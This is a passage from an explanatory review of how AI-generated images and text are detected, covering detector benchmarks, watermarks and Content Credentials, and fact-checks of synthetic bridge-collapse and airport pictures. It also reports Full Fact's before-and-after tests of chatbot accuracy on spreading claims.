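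A cautious model may therefore look worse than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 2 of the 450 real images, while the limit would have allowed 22. It might have caught many more fakes within the limit if its threshold had been lower, but its 12.7% score reflects only the verdicts it gave when asked for a plain answer.

The models above the limit had a different problem. GPT-4o's score fell from 20.7% to zero, which means more than 22 real images received a confidence value at least as high as that of every generated image. Language models often give round confidence values such as 0.95. If many real and generated images receive the same value, no threshold can separate them, even when the model has detected some useful evidence.

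#### Why convincing layouts misled the models

Yang and colleagues sorted the explanations that multimodal models gave for judging fake pictures to be real. About 66% of them cited a structured layout or template, 61% the conventions of an app screen or screenshot, and 47% the typography. Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanation for accepting a fake picture of a presentation slide was partly that the text was legible and that generators often struggle with text. Legible text was once a reasonable sign that a picture was real, but GPT Image 2 has made it misleading. The percentages are only suggestive, because a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its verdict.

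Detection also depended on how an image seemed to have circulated. Among the commercial multimodal models, average detection was 11 points lower for apparent photographs of a screen than for clean digital images, and 10 points lower for cropped pictures. Blur, glare and missing edges can account for flaws that would otherwise suggest a synthetic image. Apparent faxes raised detection by 9 points.

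Hive detected 95% of the apparent photographs of screens, compared with 39% for Opus 4.6 and none for GPT-5.4. It also detected 81% of the fake news pages, the category closest to NewsGuard's false front pages, compared with 52% for Opus 4.6. A trained detector probably has an advantage here because a convincing layout doesn't remove the traces that image generation leaves in the pixels.

Some of that advantage may come from how the team built the test. GPT Image 2 drew the glare and scan shadows in the fakes, while for the real images the researchers photographed screens and used editing software to imitate faxes and crops. A detector could separate the two sets partly by these differences. All the fakes also came from one generator, and the newest multimodal models tested are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

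The test counts every generated image as untrustworthy, whether or not its content is true, so the 75.2% is not a rate for detecting false claims. Counting images this way is reasonable for a receipt or certificate, which is useful as evidence only if it is genuine.

### Generated faces

Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, tested multimodal models on portraits. They generated 50 faces from written prompts with each of seven image generators, and took 50 real photographs from a public collection. Six models, all available by December 2025, judged the pictures one at a time. In a second experiment, each model had to pick the fake from a generated face and a real one shown side by side.

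| Generator | Six-model average, one picture | GPT-5.2, one picture | Six-model average, pairs | GPT-5.2, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.2 Pro | 80.6% | 87.9% | 83.6% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 79.4% | 84.6% | 85.7% | 94.0% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 66.1% | 84.3% | 64.4% | 88.6% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 64.9% | 78.6% | 63.8% | 82.9% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 59.5% | 78.6% | 56.7% | 72.1% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 54.5% | 72.1% | 44.3% | 62.1% |
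| Gemini 3 | 50.4% | 65.8% | 43.6% | 80.0% |

The models detected only 50.4% of images from Gemini 3 on average, compared with 79.4% for its predecessor. OpenAI's newer generator was also harder to detect than its older one, but Seedream's newer one was slightly easier. GPT-5.2 was the best detector, averaging 78.8%.

The single-picture scores are hard to interpret without a false positive rate. If the test used only generated faces, a model that called everything fake would score 100%. If it also used an equal number of real photographs, 50.4% is no better than guessing. The paper treats 50% as chance, which fits the second reading, but its description of the experiment is consistent with both.

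The pairs don't have this problem, because random guessing would be right half the time. Even so, the six models averaged 43.6% on faces from Gemini 3. Gemini 2.5 identified the fake in only 21.3% of these pairs, labelling the real photograph as fake in nearly four out of five. It evidently detected some difference between the pictures but got the labels the wrong way round. The real portraits had everyday backgrounds and lighting, and a model that associates imperfections with generated faces could make this mistake.

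Salamon and colleagues found that models had no significant advantage in recognizing images from their own company's generators. GPT-5.2, for example, did better on faces from Flux.2 Pro than on faces from either OpenAI generator.

They also asked the models to explain their verdicts on a fixed set of ten pictures, five times for each picture. One researcher checked the explanations and rated 45 of GPT-5.2's 48 usable answers as correct and reasonable. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 pointed out uneven blurring in the hair and implausible geometry in the background of one face picture generated by GPT-Image-1.5. The other four models called that picture real in every run. The researcher recorded no invented flaws, but ten pictures is a small sample and a second reviewer might have disagreed.

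### Trained detectors on newer generators

*A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports large performance losses in four research detectors, so Hive's score may not mean that trained detectors in general have kept pace with image generators. The dataset pairs 726 real images with 726 from GPT Image 2 and 726 from Google's Nano Banana 2, and it includes natural scenes, documents and pages that combine text with pictures. The generators made some images from a prompt alone, rebuilt others from a description of a real image, and altered parts of the rest.

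The table compares each detector's accuracy on this collection with its average on two collections from 2023, UFD and GenImage.

| Detector | 2023 collections | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 94% | 83% | 81% |
| GAPL | 97% | 75% | 81% |
| IAPL | 96% | 70% | 72% |
| PGC | 94% | 57% | 73% |

The detectors date from 2026, so their high scores on the 2023 collections are weak evidence of how well they handle current images. Their scores fell by between 12 and 37 points on images from GPT Image 2.

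The generators probably account for only part of the loss. Before the test, Zhang and colleagues shrank every image to 320 by 320 pixels, recompressed it and blurred it slightly, to imitate what happens to images online. PGC then flagged 80.6% of the real natural-scene photographs as fake and missed 61.1% of the matching images from GPT Image 2. Because those photographs were real, the false alarms must come from the photographs themselves or from the processing. Processing the 2023 collections the same way would show how much of the loss is due to each cause.

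The team also built its own detector, SAP-DSP, which has two branches. One examines textures and noise. The other measures edges, straight lines and the borders of letters, where errors in a generated document tend to be. Another network sets the weight of each branch for each picture. On images from GPT Image 2, SAP-DSP was 95% accurate for natural scenes, 92% for mixed pages and 88% for documents.

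Removing the branch for edges and lines lowered SAP-DSP's accuracy by five points on documents and three on natural scenes. Removing the texture branch lowered it by one point on documents and five on natural scenes. SAP-DSP was trained on half of the collection, which included pictures from both generators. Its scores show that these pictures still contain traces a detector can learn, but not that SAP-DSP would recognize pictures from a generator absent from its training data.

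### Multimodal models trained for the task

General multimodal models can explain their verdicts but are often wrong, while trained detectors usually return only a score. Researchers have tried to combine accuracy with explanation by training a multimodal model on labeled real and synthetic images.

In *Spot the Fake*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built FakeVLM from an open model with seven billion parameters. They trained it on a collection of more than 100,000 images, with written descriptions of the flaws in the fake ones. On the collection's test set, FakeVLM was 98.6% accurate, compared with 47.4% for GPT-4o. On LOKI, a collection FakeVLM had not trained on, it scored 84.3%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o and 80.1% for people.

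Learning to describe flaws seems to have helped, since a version trained only to choose between real and fake scored lower on LOKI, at 81.6%. But other multimodal models wrote the descriptions from prompts that identified which images were fake, so some of the flaws they listed may be typical of fakes but absent from the image. FakeVLM's paper also dates from March 2025, so the generators in its training data are much older than GPT Image 2.

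Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) built *So-Fake*, a harder test for social media, and have since updated it with newer generators. Its training and validation set contains about two million images, with fakes from 30 generation and editing models. A separate test set of about 100,000 images takes real pictures from Reddit, X, Instagram, Bluesky and Tumblr, and fakes from 15 commercial generators absent from the training data. A detector must classify each picture as real, fully synthetic or tampered with (only partly changed by a generator).

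Their detector, So-Fake-R1, combines visible errors with hidden traces:

1. A multimodal model describes the picture and gives a first verdict.
2. A second component examines features from a middle layer of a multimodal model, where more of the fine texture survives than at the end. It maps anomalies and gives its own verdict.
3. A fixed rule accepts the verdict if the two agree and the evidence is strong enough. This happened for 75% of the test images.
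4. For the others, another multimodal model looks at the picture again, reads both reports and decides.

So-Fake-R1 scored 91.2% on familiar kinds of data and 72.0% on the separate test set. The next table breaks down the 72.0% score and compares So-Fake-R1 with two alternatives trained on the same collection. EFFORT is a conventional trained detector, and Qwen2.5-VL is the multimodal model on which So-Fake-R1 is based. The last column gives the average after repeated resizing and compression to simulate sharing across platforms.

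| Detector | Real | Fully synthetic | Tampered | Average | Average after reposting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So-Fake-R1 | 94.0% | 71.2% | 50.8% | 72.0% | 65.9% |
| EFFORT | 94.7% | 73.6% | 28.3% | 65.5% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, fine-tuned | 86.5% | 71.0% | 38.5% | 65.3% | not tested |

So-Fake-R1 has the best average because it recognizes far more tampered pictures. On fully synthetic pictures, the kind found in a fully generated post, EFFORT did slightly better, and the two were about equally accurate on real ones. The stronger argument for So-Fake-R1 is that reposting lowered its score by only 6 points, compared with almost 14 for EFFORT (last column), and pictures on social media have usually been through some such processing. Huang and colleagues report the reposting scores only as averages, so the advantage may be smaller for fully synthetic pictures.

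Combining the two kinds of evidence helped. The first component alone averaged 64.4% and the second 59.3%. A weighted vote of the two reached 67.5%, and having a model reexamine the disputed pictures raised this to 72.0%. Hu and colleagues similarly found that, for text, a network that learned when to rely on each source beat a vote.

Better detection of synthetic pictures does not automatically make a system better at fact-checking, which depends on what it does with the result.

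### Marks that a generator leaves on purpose

A provenance mark records a picture's origin, so a checker only has to find and read the mark, whereas the detectors above have to infer the origin. OpenAI puts two kinds of provenance mark in the images it generates.

The first is Content Credentials, a record attached to the file that can include which tool made or edited it and when. The format is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The tool's maker signs the record cryptographically, so software can verify who signed it and whether anyone has altered the file since. Some camera makers and news organizations also use the standard, so a valid record can also be evidence that a photograph is real. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, since someone could use such a camera to photograph a fake image on a screen.

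The second is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. The generator makes small changes to the pixels, in a pattern that companion software can detect. A watermark holds less information than a signed record, but it is part of the picture and can survive changes that delete the record.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses both Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks. Uploading a file, converting its format or taking a screenshot can strip the Content Credentials, but the watermark may survive. OpenAI began adding Content Credentials in 2024 and SynthID in May 2026, so a screenshot of a ChatGPT picture made in 2025 will often have neither.

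Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's public checking tool, which reports whether it found a signed record, a watermark or neither. A positive result means that one of the company's tools probably processed the file, but it does not show whether that tool generated the picture or only edited it. OpenAI warns that the result also does not show whether the content is accurate or in the right context.

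#### What a missing mark means

A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real. The picture may predate the marks or come from a model that doesn't add them. Someone may have accidentally removed the record, or heavy cropping or compression may have damaged the watermark. OpenAI's *Content provenance* adds that the company's checker does not detect images from other companies' models. A clean result therefore does not rule out a picture from Gemini, even though Google's generators also use SynthID.

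Finding no readable mark may be only weak evidence that a picture is not synthetic. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pictures in breaking-news posts are synthetic, that half of those come from tools whose marks the checker can read, and that 80% of these marks survive sharing. The checker would find 80 synthetic pictures and miss 120, which would be among the 920 pictures without a readable mark. Finding no mark would therefore lower the chance that a picture is synthetic only from 20% to 13%.

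### An airport photograph and a family photograph

Two fact-checks from December 2026 show why a provenance mark needs interpretation. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026) examines a picture that seems to show a US Transportation Security Administration agent in a veil. An X user had posted it with the words "Irony in a pic." OpenAI's tool found a SynthID watermark in it, and Hive rated it 99.2% likely to be AI-generated.

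The picture also contained visible errors. A sign welcomed travelers to "United States of America" without "the", and the patch on the agent's shoulder was illegible. The sign also didn't match the agent, because it would suit a hall for arriving passengers, where officers from a different agency check people entering the country. A checker needs to know how US airports work to notice this mismatch. The watermark, the trained detector and the visible errors all supported the conclusion that the picture was synthetic.

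In the other case, Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, posted a photograph on November 28 of himself watching a football game on television with his father. OpenAI's tool found a SynthID watermark in this picture too. The next day, Khanna said he had used AI to blur some family photographs in the background, and posted a version with those photographs blocked out instead. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that the second version had no watermark and that Hive rated it unlikely to contain AI-generated content.

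The account of the blurring comes from Khanna, though the second version and Hive's result are consistent with it. The missing watermark adds little evidence by itself. Lead Stories ran Hive only on the second version, so the case doesn't show how a trained detector would have rated the edited version.

In both articles, Lead Stories wrote that the watermark indicated that the image was created with OpenAI's tools. That was right for the airport picture but too strong for Khanna's, where an AI tool had apparently changed only part of a real photograph. A platform that automatically labeled every watermarked picture "AI-generated" would make the same mistake. It would also give people a reason not to use AI for harmless edits such as protecting their family's privacy.

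The same problem could arise in Aldermouth. If a witness photographed the broken bridge and used ChatGPT to blur a victim's face, the picture could carry the same kind of watermark as the invented one. To tell them apart, a checker would want the original camera file and evidence from outside the post.

### Marks in text and the EU's rules

The European Union's AI Act has extended marking to text. OpenAI says the law requires an embedded signal, and since October 2026 it has watermarked what ChatGPT writes for users in the EU. It and several other AI providers have also signed an EU code of practice on marking AI-generated content. Watermarks and signed records do not replace any visible labels the rules require, and whether a user must add one depends on how and where the content appears.

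OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, adjusts how a model chooses words. Suppose a model is equally likely to continue a sentence with "closed" or "shut". The system makes two versions of these odds, one with 70% for "closed" and 30% for "shut", and the other with the numbers reversed. A secret key determines which version applies at that point. Averaged over the two versions, each word still has a 50% chance, so readers shouldn't notice a change in style. Software with the key can check whether a long passage contains more of the favored words than chance would produce.

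The detector often misses the watermark. In OpenAI's test of the 24 official EU languages, the detection rate ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish, at a false positive rate of 1%. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in the languages with lower detection rates. Paraphrasing or translating the text makes detection less reliable. Ordinary readers can't run the check because the text detector is available only to approved organizations, such as research institutions.

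The code of practice does not require a watermark in most short posts, such as the 25-word Aldermouth report. It exempts outputs of fewer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, because text that short rarely contains enough of the watermark's pattern to detect.

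## Checking the claim against world knowledge and outside evidence

A checker can test the claim that the Mill Street bridge fell by comparing the picture with what is known about the place and time in the text, or by looking for records of the event outside the post. Both checks address the claim more directly than image detection does, since even a perfect detector of synthetic images could not settle whether the bridge fell.

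### Details that don't belong in the scene

Fact-checkers sometimes expose a generated picture by spotting a detail that is wrong for its supposed setting. Zeng and colleagues built MIC-Bench to test whether models can do the same. They took 4,406 photographs from *The New York Times*, treated each caption as a claim, and used GPT-Image-1.5, an OpenAI image generator, to change one detail in each photograph. For example, they added a Mexico City transit sign to a street in Brooklyn and a poster for the 2014 soccer World Cup to a picture of Broadway in 1951. The changes fall into nine types: clothing, flags, gestures, signs, architecture, infrastructure, technology, branding and the natural environment. For the test set, two people checked that each edit looked realistic and contradicted the caption.

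A model receives a caption with either the original or the edited picture and classifies the pair as consistent or inconsistent. The table shows macro-F1 for some of the models. In the second column, the inserted details, such as a particular country's flag, never appeared in the training data of MIC, the team's own model. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33.

| Model | Inserted details seen in MIC's training | Inserted details new to MIC |
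|---|---|---|
| SNIFFER | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, untrained | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| MIC after its first training stage | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| MIC | 0.95 | 0.90 |

GPT-5.4-mini tended to accept the edited pictures. It is one of OpenAI's smaller models, so its score doesn't show what the company's best model could do.

MIC starts from Qwen3-VL 4B and is trained in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce reference answers. Each answer contains reasoning, a verdict, the type of error, a description of the wrong detail and an explanation of why it is wrong.

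The second stage is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to the same item, and a program scores each one. For an edited picture, the reward is

R = 0.10·format + 0.35·verdict + 0.25·type + 0.15·description + 0.15·explanation.

The first three terms are 1 if the answer gets that part right and 0 otherwise. The last two measure how close the model's wording is in meaning to the reference. For an original picture, only the format and the verdict count. The program then compares each answer with the other seven:

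A_i = (R_i − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation).

If two answers score 0.9 and six score 0.3, the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.26. The first two get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6, so training makes answers like the first two more likely and answers like the other six less likely.

MIC could have scored highly in the main test by recognizing generated pictures, because every inconsistent picture came from an image generator and every consistent one came from a camera. Zeng and colleagues checked this with 200 claims for which another generator, FLUX.2, made both the consistent and the inconsistent picture. MIC scored 0.85 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.53. MIC had therefore learned to recognize more than traces of generation, although part of its lead may still have come from them. The team also trained a version without any examples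 of flags or signs and tested it on those two types. It scored 0.84, compared with 0.63 for the best untrained model.

The explanations are less reliable than the verdicts. The researchers examined 30 of MIC's failures and found that it missed the edit in 15. In six others, it based its answer on the wrong evidence, such as a Dell storefront that wasn't in the picture. In the remaining nine, it attributed the right detail to the wrong country or brand. Some of these answers had the correct verdict, but a journalist who relied on the explanation could publish a false reason for it.

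Generators also make such mistakes without being told to. Zeng and colleagues searched MiRAGeNews, whose fake items combine invented captions with generated pictures, for fakes with a visible factual error such as the wrong national flag. On 50 of these fakes and 50 real items, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.93 and MIC scored 0.95. These errors were apparently easier to notice than the ones in MIC-Bench, which the team had designed to look plausible. But the researchers selected the fakes because they contained errors, so the result doesn't show how often a generated post contains such an error.

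All the claims in MIC-Bench are captions that people wrote about real events, and MIC is trained to judge only whether the picture suits the caption, not whether the event happened. If Aldermouth were in England and the picture showed a German road sign, MIC might well detect the mismatch. If the picture showed a plausible English street instead, "consistent" would be the correct label for MIC's task, even if the bridge were still standing.

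### Searching for evidence

To find out whether the event happened, a checker has to look outside the post. For the Aldermouth report, the work has five steps:

1. **Extract the claim.** The post makes two: the Mill Street bridge collapsed at 7:40 this morning, and the photograph shows it.
2. **Form queries.** "Mill Street Aldermouth traffic" is better than the post's own words, which will mostly find copies of the post.
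3. **Search by text and by image.** A text search looks for reports of the collapse. A reverse image search looks for earlier appearances of the photograph, and a search for other pictures of the bridge shows what it is built of.
4. **Weigh the sources.** A notice from the road authority counts for much more than ten accounts that repeat the post. A report about a different bridge, or about repairs to this one last year, counts for nothing.
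5. **Decide.** The evidence may support the claim, refute it or be too weak for a verdict.

The fourth step can go wrong in ordinary search tools. Google Lens finds pictures similar to one a user supplies, and sometimes shows an AI-written summary above the results. Full Fact used it to search for stills from misleading videos it had already checked, and reported the results in *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025). For at least ten videos, the summaries failed to identify the footage as inauthentic or made false claims about it, and in four cases they repeated the claim that had spread with the video. One summary placed a crowd on a beach at Dover, England, when the footage appears to come from Goa in India. Google attributed the errors to the search results, which included posts that paired the same picture with the false story.

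#### Similar posts from a stored collection

Some systems retrieve context without searching the web. *MRAFnd* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that fake posts about new events often reuse old tactics. The system turns a post's text and image into a single embedding and finds the five most similar posts in a stored collection, where posts aren't labeled true or false. A multimodal model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, reads the five in order and takes notes on suspicious patterns, then repeats this in reverse order so that the first posts don't have too much influence. Two copies of the model then judge the new post, each using a different set of notes. If their verdicts differ, a third copy decides.

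The table compares MRAFnd's accuracy with that of the same model working alone and that of FactAgent, the text checker whose tools include a web search.

| Method | Weibo | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B alone | 78.2% | 80.3% | 68.3% |
| FactAgent | 82.1% | 84.0% | 71.4% |
| MRAFnd | 84.8% | 86.3% | 73.6% |

MRAFnd improved on the model alone by five to seven points. Removing retrieval lowered macro-F1 on Weibo by 3.3 points, about half of the gain there. Replacing 30% of the retrieved posts with random ones lowered macro-F1 by about 4% to 5% on average, roughly as much as removing retrieval did on Weibo.

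For the Aldermouth report, MRAFnd would probably retrieve posts about other bridge collapses. These posts could show that hoaxers like this kind of story, but real collapses produce similar posts. None would contain information about Mill Street this morning.

#### Current models with a search engine

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, fall 2026) tests what web search adds for newer models. Models were given an image with no caption and asked whether the facts support the situation it shows. The 1,527 test images include generated pictures of documented situations, so the correct answer for a synthetic picture can be "supported". Each model first judged from the image alone, then worked as an agent that could take up to 24 actions, including web searches, reverse image searches, reading pages and comparing pictures. The researchers blocked fact-checking sites so that the models couldn't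 copy a published verdict.

The table gives two scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and refuted images, so guessing would score 50%. The other score counts a verdict only if it is correct and the model's explanation gives sufficient evidence for it.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, image alone | Balanced accuracy, with search | Correct with sufficient evidence, image alone | Correct with sufficient evidence, with search |
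|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 68.7% | 71.7% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.7% | 72.3% | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, trained for the task | not tested | 79.1% | not tested | 52.3% |

Search helped the models justify their verdicts much more than it improved their accuracy. With search, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy rose by only two points, but the share of its answers that were both correct and well supported rose from under 4% to about half. The published rates imply that it was right on about 75% of the images with search, so roughly a third of its correct verdicts still lacked sufficient evidence.

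Searching barely improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy because the model rejected most images with or without it. It accepted only 29% of the supported images without searching and 30% after searching.

Search helped more with pictures from recent generators. On images that GPT Image 2 made for the test, the small Qwen model had a balanced accuracy of 53.0% from the image alone, which is close to guessing. It reached 66.4% with search and 78.8% after training. Removing web search from the trained model cut its rate of well-supported answers from 52.3% to 35.9%, and removing image search cut it to 40.0%. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded all the answers and had also helped train the small model, so the trained model's narrow lead over GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that it is better.

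Real posts with captions have been about as hard. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to check such claims with evidence from the web or a supplied collection. A verdict earned credit only if the evidence behind it was good enough, and the winning system scored 0.55. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Drchal, 2026) describes the third-place system, which did fairly well with only one reverse image search per picture and one request to a multimodal model per claim.

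#### When the search finds the original

Retrieval has another limit when the claim is made through video. For *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), professional editors and researchers made 222 misleading videos, most of them by cutting, reordering or combining real footage. In about a third, they used AI to swap a face, change an object or insert an invented segment. They kept only videos whose deception GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to detect from the video alone.

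A model under test examines frames from the video, guesses what the original footage showed and searches for it. It compares each promising result with the video, lists what seems false and decides whether to search again. The first query is hard to write because a plain summary of the video would describe the false story, so the model has to pick out details that are probably authentic.

Each video contains three to five false points. GPT-5.5 did best of nine models, identifying 61.4% of the points and every point in 43.2% of the videos. Three researchers with editing experience, who could also search, found 57.5% of the points in a sample of 54 videos. Claude Opus 4.6 raised false alarms on 5.0% of 60 authentic videos, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16.7%.

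GPT-5.5 identified 82% to 99% of the points when the editors had made the fake by splicing several real videos together, but only 11% to 17% when they had used AI. The models often detected that an inserted segment didn't belong but attributed it to another real video. They also tended to stop searching after finding the original footage, before identifying what had changed. However, accuracy peaked at six rounds of searching and then fell as irrelevant results accumulated.

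A fully generated post is harder to check in one respect, because there is no original to find. Even for real footage, image search often failed in Yu and colleagues' test. Google Lens found 26% of the source videos, compared with 60% for the best text search.

### When no report is evidence of no collapse

Suppose that a checker searches for the collapse and finds no local report. How much this should count depends on how likely a report would be by that time if the bridge had fallen. Call that probability q, and let p be the chance of a collapse before the search. If nobody would independently report a collapse that never happened, then after an empty search the chance is

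P(collapse | no report) = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p).

The table starts from an even chance, p = 0.5, and uses invented but plausible values of q.

| Time of the search | q | Chance of a collapse after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00, twenty minutes after the supposed collapse | 0.10 | 47% |
| 9:00 | 0.60 | 29% |
| Noon | 0.98 | 2% |

An empty search at eight o'clock barely changes how likely the claim is to be true. By noon, a real bridge collapse that left two cars in the river would have brought reporters, a police statement and road closures, so finding no trace of any of them comes close to refuting the claim.

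Even after enough time has passed, q is high only if somebody has a reason to report the event and the search can reach the report. A bridge collapse would attract coverage almost anywhere, but a cracked parapet in a town without a newspaper might never be reported. The search engine may also be slow to index new pages, or the local paper may be behind a paywall. If q were still 0.30 at noon, the chance of a collapse after an empty search would be 41%. A model that treats every empty search as a sign of falsehood would reject true reports of recent and minor events. FactAgent made the opposite mistake when it treated the absence of a contradicting article as a sign that a story was real.

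A similar hoax occurred in Lancaster, in northwest England, in December 2025. After a 3.3-magnitude earthquake shook the area one night, a fake picture, apparently made with AI, spread on social media. It showed major damage to the Carlisle Bridge. According to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025), the rail operator Network Rail learned of the picture at 12:30 a.m. and stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the line closed for about an hour and a half and 32 services were delayed.

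At that hour, Network Rail could not have concluded from the lack of news reports that the bridge was safe. A search might even have made the picture more believable, because a real earthquake had happened in the right place. Wang and colleagues warn of this kind of error, where evidence about the same place concerns a different fact. Reports of the tremor were evidence that damage was possible, but someone had to look at the bridge to tell whether it was damaged. In Aldermouth, too, calling the road authority or checking the traffic camera would be more useful at eight o'clock than any number of searches.

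### Whether a synthetic-image detector helps a fact-checker

A system that searches for evidence could also use the output of a synthetic-image detector. *Fact or Fake?* tests whether this helps by comparing five image detectors, an evidence-based checker and a hybrid of the two approaches.

The checker works in two stages. In the first, a multimodal model chooses a tool such as web search or image analysis, examines the result and chooses the next one. It explores several such sequences as the branches of a tree and concentrates on the branches with the best scores. A branch's score is

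V = λ·S_T + (1 − λ)·S_C,

where S_T measures how varied and coherent the investigation has been, S_C measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, and λ sets the balance between them. In the second stage, one copy of the model argues that the post is false and another that it is true. A third judges the debate. The hybrid does the same but also receives a detector's verdict on the image, with its confidence, as a piece of evidence.

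The team used two collections, MMFakeBench and DGM4. Most of the fakes in MMFakeBench have false text or a picture that doesn't match the text, while DGM4 has many altered faces. The table gives the F1 scores.

| System | MMFakeBench | DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best image detector | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Hybrid | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Evidence-based checker | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The detector's verdict made the checker worse on both collections. In one example, a face swap was so convincing that the detector classified the picture as real with high confidence. The hybrid then cut short its examination of the image. It found accurate sources for the text, and the judge labeled the post real.

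The paper concludes that verification should focus on the combined claim of the image and text, because most of the fakes in MMFakeBench have no altered pixels for a detector to find.

The comparison between the checker and the hybrid is stronger evidence for this than the gap between the checker and the detectors, because the checker and the detectors may have been scored on different selections of posts. On MMFakeBench, the detectors' accuracy and recall can both be correct only if more than three quarters of the items belonged to one class, while the checker's scores fit a more even mix. The detectors also date from 2020 to 2024, and a better one might have misled the checker less often. On DGM4, the checker was right only 55% of the time, so searching for evidence did little to expose altered faces.

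There is a good case for giving detectors more than the minor role the paper recommends when a photograph is the only evidence a post offers. Suppose that at eight o'clock a reader gives an anonymous account's 25 words about Mill Street a 20% chance of being true, and that a genuine photograph of the broken span would raise this to nearly 100%. If the reader then learns that the picture is synthetic, the chance should return to about 20%, or lower if hoaxers attach synthetic pictures more often than witnesses do. Knowing how the picture was made doesn't refute the report, but it removes almost all the support for it, which no search could do so early in the morning.

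The weight a detector's result deserves also depends on whether it flags an image or passes it. In Yang and colleagues' test on documents and screenshots, the commercial detector Hive flagged 75.2% of the generated images and 0.9% of the real ones. A flag from Hive would therefore multiply the odds that such an image is synthetic by about 84, but a pass would only divide them by about four. The hybrid failed on the face swap because it relied on a pass. A system that used flags from an accurate detector and largely ignored passes would avoid that error, although *Fact or Fake?* did not test such a system.

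Detectors of machine-generated images are still useful when the image and text are treated as one claim, because a synthetic news photograph misleads readers even when the text is true. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* describes two pictures of ruined buildings that probably came from an AI tool. Google Lens labeled both as made with Google AI, and the outlets removed them after Full Fact contacted them. A checker that searched only for evidence of an earthquake would have approved both the articles and their pictures.

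### Chatbots before and after a fact-check

Tests on fixed collections of claims can't show how models handle claims that are spreading now. Since February 2026, Full Fact has tested several chatbot models on many of the claims it checks, asking a neutrally worded question about each one just before publishing its article and again afterward. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, and ChatGPT 5.

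In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before it had published its check and six after. At least ten of the 33 involved AI-generated pictures or videos that one or more models labelled as real. One showed a cabin window on a Ryanair flight, and Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all labelled it genuine. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error, labelling real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

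Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate or used to rank the models. The before-and-after comparison is more useful. Once Full Fact's article on the Ryanair picture was online, every model that had been wrong about it gave the right answer. Grok and one Gemini model also drew on Full Fact's articles to correct themselves, Grok about a picture of burning ambulances and Gemini about a false story that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. This suggests that the models could use a published verdict but often couldn't reach it from the evidence available earlier.

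Models sometimes gave wrong answers even after a fact-check had been published. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called an AI-generated picture of Earth a real photograph from the Artemis II mission, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated. Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that Mamdani was not the mayor.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the interface for developers, which differs from the ChatGPT most people use. It also said that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. A model that can't open such a link has to answer from the question and whatever it finds by searching, so some errors may not be failures to judge a picture. X did not respond to questions about Grok.

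Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that test after Full Fact contacted it about the errors, when the fact-checks were already online and available to Gemini.

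## Tests on posts whose text and image are both generated

Most of the tests so far gave a model only one kind of generated content, such as an article without a picture or the fake documents in SYNCRED-BENCH. MIC-Bench used altered news photographs but kept their human-written captions. Several collections published since 2024 contain posts whose text and picture are both generated, and the picture usually illustrates the text. On one collection's main test, detectors that judged text and picture together had F1 scores from 0.07 to 0.99, depending largely on whether they had trained on similar posts.

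### MiRAGeNews: invented captions with pictures to match

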